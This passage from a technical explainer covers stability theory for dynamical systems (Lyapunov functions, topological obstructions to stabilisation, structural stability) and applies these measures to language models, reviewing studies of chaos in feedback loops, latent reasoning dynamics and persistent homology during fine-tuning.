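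These examples don't settle dimension four, where an exotic ball would have to fit inside ordinary four-dimensional space. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's exotic spheres do not fit smoothly into the standard sphere even after a ball is removed.

Engineers can usually ignore these exceptions because they aim for exponentially stable equilibria, where the linear approximation ẋ = Ax is also stable. In every dimension, a simple path through stable systems connects such a system to ẋ = −x. The first part of the path is ẋ = f(sx)/s as s falls from 1 to 0. For each positive s, this is the original system measured in different units, so it stays stable, and in the limit it becomes ẋ = Ax. The second part follows the straight line from A to −I. The system stays stable along this line because each eigenvalue λ of A becomes (1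 − t)λ − t as t rises from 0 to 1, and its real part is always negative.

### Why training may take another path

Training is not designed to follow a path of stable systems, and the straight line between two stable systems can pass through unstable ones. Jongeneel gives an example with two linear systems in the plane. The first is ẋ = −x, ẏ = 10x − y, and the second is ẋ = −x + 10y, ẏ = −y. Every trajectory of both systems converges to the origin. Halfway along the line between them, the system is ẋ = −x + 5y, ẏ = 5x − y, and a state that starts at (1, 1) grows like e^(4t). The systems along the line are unstable except in roughly the first and last 1%.

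Ordinary training can follow exactly this line. Suppose we start from the first system and fit its four coefficients to velocities from the second by gradient descent on the mean squared error, with the sampled states spread evenly over all directions. The error is then proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of coefficients, so each step moves the coefficients straight toward those of the second system. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the model is unstable from step 1 to step 43, although the error falls at every step. By step 43 the error has fallen by about 99.99%, so stopping there because the fit looks excellent would leave an unstable model.

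A detour through −x stays stable. We first reduce the 10 in the first system to zero and then raise the other coefficient from zero to 10. Both eigenvalues stay at −1. The training error also falls along this path, but less steeply.

In this example the index does reveal the problem, since it drops from 1 to −1 about 1% of the way through the change. At that moment the system has a line of equilibria, which crosses the boundary of any region around the origin.

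Even when two sets of network weights define the same stable controller, every continuous path between them may pass through an unstable system. Suppose the system is ẋ = x + u and a two-layer linear network supplies u = −w₁w₂x. The closed loop, ẋ = (1 − w₁w₂)x, is stable if w₁w₂ > 1. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give ẋ = −3x, but on any continuous path between them w₁ passes through zero, where the system is ẋ = x, which is unstable.

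Engineers can reduce the risk by checking that the old model's Lyapunov function V also decreases under the new model. If it does, V decreases under every weighted average of the two velocity fields. This doesn't cover models made by averaging the network weights, because a network's output is generally not linear in its weights, so each model that will run needs its own check. Manek and Kolter's models avoid this problem because they are stable by construction for any bounded weights, but they have the restrictions described earlier.

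Even if an equilibrium is stable at every step of the change, a small push may be enough to move the state out of its region of attraction. Kvalheim uses the family ẋ = t⁴x − x³, where t is the parameter that changes. At t = 0, the equilibrium at zero attracts every state. For t > 0, we follow the stable equilibrium at x = t², whose region of attraction ends at zero. At t = 0.1, this equilibrium is at 0.01, and a push of slightly more than 0.01 in the negative direction sends the state to the equilibrium at −0.01. Kvalheim's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the equilibria along the whole path to form one asymptotically stable set.

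### Tests that can only fail a system

An asymptotically stable equilibrium must have index (−1)ⁿ, so an equilibrium with any other index is not asymptotically stable. Having this index does not prove asymptotic stability, as the rotated field shows. Such conditions are called topological obstructions. They are useful mainly before training, because they can show that the controller we want does not exist.

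As noted earlier, a region of attraction has the topology of Euclidean space, so it cannot cover a room with a pillar. A pendulum that can rotate freely has the same problem without any obstacle. Its angle repeats after a full turn and its angular velocity can be any number, so its states form a cylinder. The states with zero angular velocity, one for each angle, form a loop around this cylinder. If a continuous controller brought every state to the upright position, the motion would eventually carry the whole loop into a small neighbourhood of that position, where it could be shrunk to a point. A loop around a cylinder cannot be shrunk to a point, so no such controller exists.

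A controller that counts turns avoids the obstruction because it represents the angle as a point on a line instead of a circle. But if someone spins the pendulum once and leaves it upright, this controller swings it back through a full turn to reset the count.

Roger Brockett published another condition in 1983, for systems ẋ = f(x, u). If a smooth controller can make an equilibrium asymptotically stable, the velocities available near it must include every sufficiently small vector. This follows from the index of the closed loop, which is 1 or −1 on a small sphere around the equilibrium. Subtracting a small constant vector c from the velocity keeps the field non-zero on the sphere, so the index does not change. A field with no zeros inside the sphere would have index 0, so the new field must be zero somewhere inside, and the original velocity there is c.

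A wheeled robot that can drive forwards, drive backwards and turn on the spot fails the condition. Its position and heading follow ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ and θ̇ = ω, where the controller sets v and ω. Near the heading θ = 0, the robot cannot move purely sideways, because ẋ = 0 requires v = 0, which makes ẏ = 0. So no smooth controller that depends only on the current state can make a parking position asymptotically stable, however large the network or the training set. A controller that depends on time or switches abruptly can still park the robot by moving it back and forth. The condition also applies to ReLU networks, which are not smooth, because it follows from Kvalheim's 2022 theorem, which requires only a continuous closed loop with a single trajectory from each state.

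That theorem also gives tests for sets other than points. In one example, the states form a Möbius band (a strip joined to itself with a half twist), and the aim is to attract them to the band's central circle. The controller can choose only how fast to move, forward or backward, along the direction fixed for each state. A curve just beside the central circle goes round the band twice before it closes. Along this curve, the available direction turns twice relative to the band, whereas a vector field that attracts states to the circle does not turn. No continuous controller can therefore make the circle attract the states. For limit cycles, however, the theorem can be uninformative, because an attracting cycle and a repelling one that run in the same direction pass the same test.

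A family of systems can fail a test that each member passes on its own. Kvalheim rotates the planar field x through angles α from 0° to 360° and, at each stage, looks at the arrow at the point on the unit circle with angle α. That arrow points at angle 2α, so it turns twice over the full rotation. If every field in the family were asymptotically stable, the average-velocity construction, with a suitable time for each state, would deform them all into −x at once without creating another equilibrium. For −x, the arrow at angle α points at α + 180°, so it turns only once. The number of turns can't change from two to one during the deformation, so at least one field in the family is not asymptotically stable, though the test does not identify which.

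### Structural stability

Stability can survive small changes to the whole system. A system is structurally stable if, after any sufficiently small change to it, a continuous and reversible coordinate transformation matches the new trajectories with the original ones and preserves their direction. The change to the system must be small in the slopes of f as well as its values, as the earlier example x → 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x) showed.

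Jacob Palis and Stephen Smale proved that all Morse–Smale systems are structurally stable. In such a system, recurrent motion consists of finitely many equilibria and limit cycles, all of them hyperbolic. An equilibrium is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has zero real part. In addition, wherever the set of states that converge to one equilibrium or cycle meets the set of states that came from another, the two sets must cross rather than just touch.

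The theorem holds for sufficiently small changes but gives no threshold. The field rotated by 89° is hyperbolic, but adding only 0.018x makes it unstable, because 0.018 exceeds cos 89°, which is about 0.0175. At 90°, adding any positive multiple of x makes it unstable.

### Approximating a system for unlimited time

A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Earlier theorems showed that neural ODEs can approximate other systems for a limited time, with error bounds that grow exponentially with that time. Results for unlimited time mostly required a single attracting equilibrium. *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees* (Ságodi and Park, 2026) uses structural stability to cover systems with several attractors.

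The first theorem concerns Morse–Smale systems on a bounded region in which every trajectory ends at a hyperbolic equilibrium. On the region's boundary, the inward component of the velocity must be at least some fixed positive amount. The networks must be able to approximate the values and slopes of any smooth function, as networks with tanh neurons can. ReLU networks must be smoothed first. Under these conditions, for any positive ε and δ, there is a finite network whose trajectories stay within ε of the true ones for all time from most starting states. The fraction of starting states for which this fails is less than δ.

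The exception is necessary because the network may slightly misplace the boundary between two regions of attraction. Suppose the true system is ẋ = x − x³, with stable equilibria at −1 and 1, and the network has learned ẋ = x − x³ + 0.001. The boundary moves from 0 to about −0.001. States between these two values, which make up 0.025% of the starting states between −2 and 2, go to the wrong equilibrium, about 2 away from the correct one. Other states near zero move away from it too early or too late, and for ε = 0.01 the total excluded fraction is about 2%.

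For the remaining states, the proof bounds the trajectory error by Kν/λ, where ν is the largest error in the velocity, K limits how much errors grow before the state nears an attractor, and λ is the slowest rate of convergence near the attractor. Because trajectories converge exponentially there, old errors shrink as new ones arise, so the total stays bounded.

For limit cycles, Ságodi and Park also rescale the speed on part of the model's cycle until its period exactly matches the true one. Otherwise, even if the cycles have exactly the same shape, a model with a period of 1.001 seconds will be half a cycle away from a system with a period of 1 second after about 500 seconds. The theorem shows that a network with the exact period exists, but someone who estimates the period from noisy data will almost never find that network.

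They also consider continuous attractors, such as a line of equilibria that stores a memory as a position along it. These are not structurally stable, because almost any small change to the system breaks up the line. Their approximation replaces the line with a row of separate stable equilibria less than ε apart, so the stored value drifts slightly and then stops.

Another theorem uses ε and δ to bound the average error. For squared error, the bound is ε² + δD², where D is the diameter of the region. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and D = 10, this is 0.01 + 1, so nearly all of it comes from the 1% of starting states that the guarantee excludes.

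All these theorems prove that a good network exists, but they do not guarantee that training will find it. The accuracy the network needs depends on λ, K and the true boundaries between regions of attraction, which are unknown if the system is unknown. The theorems also do not apply to chaotic systems such as the Lorenz system.

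## The same measurements on language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text is the state of a discrete-time system, and adding a token is one step. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so the starting text determines everything that follows. If the program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the system is random.

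A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer turns these lists into new ones, called activations or hidden states. Researchers usually measure distances between activations because two texts can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Why Lyapunov proofs are hard to carry over

A Lyapunov proof needs an equilibrium where the system should end up, and a language model has no obvious one. The text grows at every step, so no state can recur until the text fills the context window, the longest text the network can process. A finished answer could count as an equilibrium, because nothing changes after the model outputs its stop token. But wrong and harmful answers end with the same token, so a proof of convergence would show only that the model stops.

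The state is also enormous. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) studied a small model with 1,536 numbers per token and a window of 3,096 tokens, or about 4.8 million numbers in each layer. The largest system that a verifier handled in earlier sections had ten variables. The grid that needed about ten trillion samples in ten dimensions would need more than 10¹¹⁶⁵ samples for even one embedding of 896 numbers. A Lyapunov function would also have to handle sudden jumps whenever a different token becomes the most likely. Under random sampling, the function could usually be expected to decrease only on average.

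Homotopy tests need known obstacles and a continuous path, but there is no agreed map of which activations count as obstacles, and a language model's state jumps from one point to the next. High dimension also makes obstacles less useful for telling routes apart. In three dimensions, a column separates routes because it contains a line that runs from floor to ceiling, but an obstacle in 896 dimensions would need an 894-dimensional core to do the same.

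Proofs become possible if we simplify the system. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fixes the prompt and gives the network one further input x. Instead of picking a token, the program averages the embeddings eₜ of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities pₜ, and uses the average as the next input:

F(x) = Σ pₜ(x) eₜ.

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, F is a smooth map on lists of 896 numbers. Some recent reasoning methods feed back similar averages, but their context grows as they run.

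Jones proves that F shrinks the distance between any two states if T exceeds D²L/4. Here D is the largest distance between two token embeddings, and L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change in x. The loop then has a single equilibrium that attracts every state, and the distance to it is a Lyapunov function. Given the measured stretching, this threshold is at least 2,700, more than a thousand times the highest temperature at which the unsteered loop was chaotic. At such temperatures all tokens would be almost equally likely, so the output would be gibberish.

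Another proof covers a simplified loop that has no network and computes the probabilities directly from x. The function ½‖x‖² − T ln Σ exp(eₜ · x/T) then decreases at every step that changes the state, which rules out cycles and chaos. With the network included, the loop can settle into cycles such as "is it is it", so no function of the state can decrease at every step.

Jones used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, to prove that three particular cycles exist in the full network's feedback loop and are locally stable, meaning that they attract nearby states. Two of them, with periods of two and three steps, exist at the same settings. But the certified region around the two-step cycle extends only 2⁻⁶⁸¹, or about 10⁻²⁰⁵, in each coordinate, which is far smaller than ordinary rounding errors.

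### A small change to the prompt

Jaca and colleagues kept the growing text and tested for sensitivity instead of seeking a proof. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. They added a random vector of length about 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, roughly the smallest change that their 16-bit arithmetic allowed, and compared the altered run with the original under greedy decoding.

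In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the runs separated quickly. Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

The jump explains why the fit fails. If the distance jumps from 10⁻⁴ to 1 in a single step, the growth rate for that step is 9.2. If it jumps from 10⁻⁶ to 1, the rate is 13.8. The result depends on how small a disturbance the researcher chose, whereas a true Lyapunov exponent does not.

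The altered prompt also stays in the context throughout the run, so the experiment compares two systems with slightly different fixed inputs as well as two starting states. A further test by Jaca and colleagues, which let the network use only the most recent tokens, shows how much this matters. Very short context windows led to almost immediate divergence, and long ones to later divergence. With windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt dropped out of range before any token had changed, and the runs never diverged.

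Pairs of runs separated under several distance measures, but for the same pair, some measures showed gradual growth in distance and others a sudden step. Distances between sentence embeddings grew more smoothly, and three sentence encoders gave similar results. The estimated fractal dimension of the trajectories also depended on the distance measure.

Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that language models operate near the edge of chaos. The evidence for sensitivity is good, but the case for chaos is weaker without an exponent. They acknowledge that they followed trajectories in only one model, and they recommend using these quantities for comparison and diagnosis, not as precise constants. They did not test whether the measurements predict when runs of a new prompt will diverge.

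### Exponents of a continuous loop

An exponent is well defined for the loop in which Jones feeds back averages, because the loop is smooth and its state has a fixed size. Its derivative is

DF = (1/T) Σₚ J,

where J is the derivative of the network and Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. (This form applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output.) At high temperature 1/T is small. At low temperature one token usually has nearly all the probability, and Σₚ almost vanishes. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9.

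To estimate the exponent, Jones followed two copies of the loop and reset the distance between them to 10⁻⁶ after every step. He discarded the first 300 steps and used the next 300 for the estimate. He classified a setting as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. Exact derivatives at 448 settings gave exponents within 0.0041 of these estimates.

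The scans varied the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in a middle layer. In one scan of 262,144 settings, 30% were chaotic by this test. Some of that chaos was temporary. Of 192 chaotic settings chosen at random, 49 had settled into a cycle after 100,000 steps.

Chaos also occurred without steering in eleven of fourteen models, and with steering in models of 70 billion parameters or more. The meaning of the steering vector did not seem to matter. In one scan, a vector computed from philosophical sentences made 6.8% of settings chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length made 7.6% to 12.5% chaotic.

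### A repeating text over a chaotic state

In one run, Jones steered Qwen2.5-0.5B with a vector computed from hostile sentences, at a temperature of about 1.55. The most likely token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 recorded steps. Yet the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences between two copies nearly doubled with each repetition of the cycle.

The most likely tokens can repeat exactly while their probabilities keep changing. At the last position in the cycle, a double line break always had the highest probability, but that probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. The states stayed in seven separate groups, one for each position, and moved chaotically within them. Along one line of 1,400 temperatures, the states moved chaotically at 182, and at 65 of those the most likely text repeated exactly.

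A monitor based only on the most likely tokens would classify these runs as periodic and miss information that affects later steps, which is a good reason to keep studying the internal dynamics. This doesn't show that the hidden variation is dangerous, since it never changed the most likely token during the recording. Jones didn't test any safety properties and states that instability is neither misalignment nor evidence of it.

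### Predictions on new cases

Jones made some forecasts before running the trajectories that would test them. As steering increases past a critical value, the cycle "is it" meets an unstable cycle and both disappear, but trajectories still slow down near where they were. There the state's position u along one direction changes after each round of two steps according to

u → u + aε + bu²,

where ε is the distance past the critical value. The coefficients a and b come from the network's derivatives, with nothing fitted to the trajectories. If ε is small, u changes very little in each round and takes a long time to pass zero. The formula correctly predicted crossings of 144 rounds at ε = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 14 rounds at ε = 10⁻⁴.

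The advance test used 48 crossings near four other places where a cycle disappears. A continuous version of the formula predicted 42 of them to within one round, and the other six were 3.1% to 5.2% shorter than forecast. Jones had required every main forecast to be within one round, so both stages of the test formally failed, although the predictions were still accurate for a network with half a billion parameters.

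The exponent also indicated which runs were reproducible. A graphics processor rounds differently depending on how many requests it handles at once. When only that number changed, 190 of 192 chaotic runs separated by more than 1%, at roughly the time their exponents implied, while 182 of 192 periodic runs stayed within 1%. These runs used 64-bit arithmetic, but in a common 16-bit format almost all runs, including the periodic ones, separated within two steps.

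Regrouping requests can also change answers. On 256 school mathematics problems, regrouping changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking, a method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model, and 2.3% with greedy written reasoning. The difference was much smaller in three dedicated reasoning models, where regrouping changed 14.5% to 28.9% of answers with Soft Thinking and 10.2% to 21.5% with ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all of the changes in these three models occurred on problems where the response reached a length limit.

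Jones found no sign that chaos in the loop predicts mistakes in ordinary answers. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked for 4,000 products of two-digit numbers, its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts for which the unsteered loop was chaotic. Adjusting for problem difficulty eliminated this gap, leaving accuracy an estimated 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts (95% interval −1.4 to 1.7). The spread of the first token's probabilities alone explained nearly the whole gap, and it is far easier to compute than a Lyapunov exponent.

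### Why step lengths do not give an exponent

Some models reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared two training methods for such models, CODI and COCONUT. Both used GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, and produced six hidden vectors z₁ to z₆ before each answer. The researchers measured what they call Lyapunov sensitivity:

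λ(t) = ln(‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖).

The measure is positive when a step is longer than the one before it. It was negative throughout for CODI, which the paper describes as a stable attractor. COCONUT, which the paper describes as unstable and expanding, had a sharp positive peak in the middle. Adding SIM-CoT training, which ties each hidden vector to a written reasoning step, removed the peak.

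λ(t) is computed from a single trajectory, so it can differ from the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. In a system that halves x and doubles y at every step, a trajectory starting at (1, 0) moves to (0.5, 0), then (0.25, 0), and so on. Each step is half as long as the last, so λ(t) is always ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. But a trajectory starting at (1, 0.001) moves away from the first, and the distance between them doubles at every step, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 ≈ +0.69.

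Averaging λ(t) over a longer run does not recover the Lyapunov exponent, because the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length to the first's. In the chaotic logistic map, the average therefore tends to zero from almost every starting point, although the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2.

The measure is somewhat related to sensitivity. If the same rule applies at every step, zₜ₋₁ and zₜ are two starting states, and λ(t) measures how the distance between them changes in one step. But the two states may be far apart, and comparing them tests only one direction. In latent reasoning, the context also grows, so the same rule does not apply to both states.

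Duraipandian and colleagues also added noise to the inputs and reran the models, which is closer to a true test of sensitivity. With SIM-CoT training, the noise disturbed COCONUT's hidden vectors more than CODI's, relative to the size of the vectors. They point out that COCONUT's vectors are smaller, which inflates this ratio, so the comparison depends on the distance measure.

It is also unclear whether these measurements predict correct answers. Duraipandian and colleagues pooled the training and test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so their results do not show what would happen on unseen questions. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of CODI, with correct answers linked to shorter paths in the discussion but slightly longer ones in the appendix. The researchers acknowledge that linking these patterns to reasoning would require causal tests, and they suggest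 trying larger models and other datasets.

### Barcodes during fine-tuning

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of activations, so it does not need neighbouring trajectories. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used it to follow four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They trained each model to be helpful, harmless or both. At intervals, they ran the model on a fixed set of prompts, recorded the activations at the last token, and computed barcodes from samples of 160 points.

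The loop bars changed most near the beginning of training. To test whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the saved models and recalculated the changes. The early concentration was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal. The initial burst also appeared in simple measurements, including the movement of the cloud's centre and the change in its variance, but these measurements soon fell back while the barcodes kept changing.

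Those later changes may contain information that the simpler measurements miss, but they could also be partly noise. A Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension produced about 238 loop bars, although a Gaussian distribution has no loop. Small movements of the points can shift many such bars without a meaningful change in shape.

The evidence that the three training goals can be distinguished is weaker than the paper suggests. Three of the models had three runs per goal, covering only the early part of training, and permutation tests found no separation (p = 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998). The full training runs did show differences, but there was only one run per goal, so the researchers could not test whether these differences exceeded the variation between runs. The differences were also much weaker when the clouds included the last 16 tokens instead of only the last one. All the barcodes used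 Euclidean distance, so it is unknown how much another distance would change them.

The results suggest a connection with behaviour. In three models, refusals of harmful prompts stayed near 2–3% throughout, even though the activations were changing. In the fourth, which had already been trained to follow instructions, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%. Malhotra and colleagues also compared the barcode changes with changes in the next-token probabilities. The barcode changes peaked five training steps earlier in five of nine comparisons and at the same time in the other four. Models were saved every five steps, so the true lead could be very short. Nobody has yet used the barcodes to predict refusals in a new training run, which would be a much stronger test.

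### Adversarial inputs and linear probes

Malhotra and colleagues summarised each barcode by 41 numbers, which they took from work by Aideen Fay and colleagues on activations under adversarial influence. A linear probe is the natural alternative to barcodes for detecting attacks. It is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's components and compares it with a threshold. The geometric baselines in the fine-tuning study did not include a linear probe, so they do not show whether one would do as well as barcodes.

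If an attack adds the same vector to every activation in a layer, as steering does, the distances between activations stay the same, so the barcode does not change. A linear probe separates the original activations from the shifted ones perfectly if the vector is long enough. A probe can also classify a single prompt, while a barcode of this kind needs a set of prompts.

Barcodes can also detect differences that a linear probe misses. If normal activations fill a disc and adversarial ones form a ring around the same centre, no linear probe can separate them well, but only the ring's barcode has a long loop bar. It is worth testing both methods on the same unseen attacks, because a high score for barcodes alone would not show that the topology was needed.

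### Persistent homology as a training signal

In *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, Pan, Xu and Peng (2026) used persistent homology to change a model, not just to measure it. They represented each prompt and each reference answer in a training batch as a point. They computed the bars for connected pieces and kept only the edges that merged two pieces, which form a minimum spanning tree. An edge between a prompt and an answer is a bridge. The loss is lower when the direction from the model's prompt activations to its answer activations matches the bridge's direction.

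For example, if two prompts lie at 0 and 1 on a line and two answers lie at 3 and 7, the edges join 0 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 7. The only bridge runs from the prompt at 1 to the answer at 3, which may belong to the other prompt. The method assumes that the overall arrangement of prompts and answers is a better guide than the individual pairs.

The researchers tested this assumption on Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the bridges with simpler targets. A separate model scored the answers to held-out prompts.

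| Target for the model's direction | Score | Win rate against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | – |
| Random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% |
| The prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% |
| Nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% |
| Bridge from persistent homology | 67.8 | 58.4% |

The bridges gave the best result, a gain of 3.6 points, but aiming for the nearest answer accounted for 2.6 of them. The remaining point is about as large as the effect of changing the loss weight. Halving the weight lowered the score by 1.3 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 0.9. Pan and colleagues trained each version only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

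The distances are questionable because the prompts are represented by activations from the last layer and the reference answers by averages of input embeddings, which may not use comparable coordinates. The "trajectory" is also only the difference between two averages, so it leaves out everything that happens while the model produces its answer.

There is still a case for further work, since the full method also improved scores on a second dataset and on Llama-3-8B. Pan and colleagues suggest exploring loops and higher-dimensional holes as well as connected pieces. In a second experiment, they trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and guided the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. This guidance raised the score on a standard benchmark from 84.5 to 87.2 without persistent homology, and to 87.4 with it.
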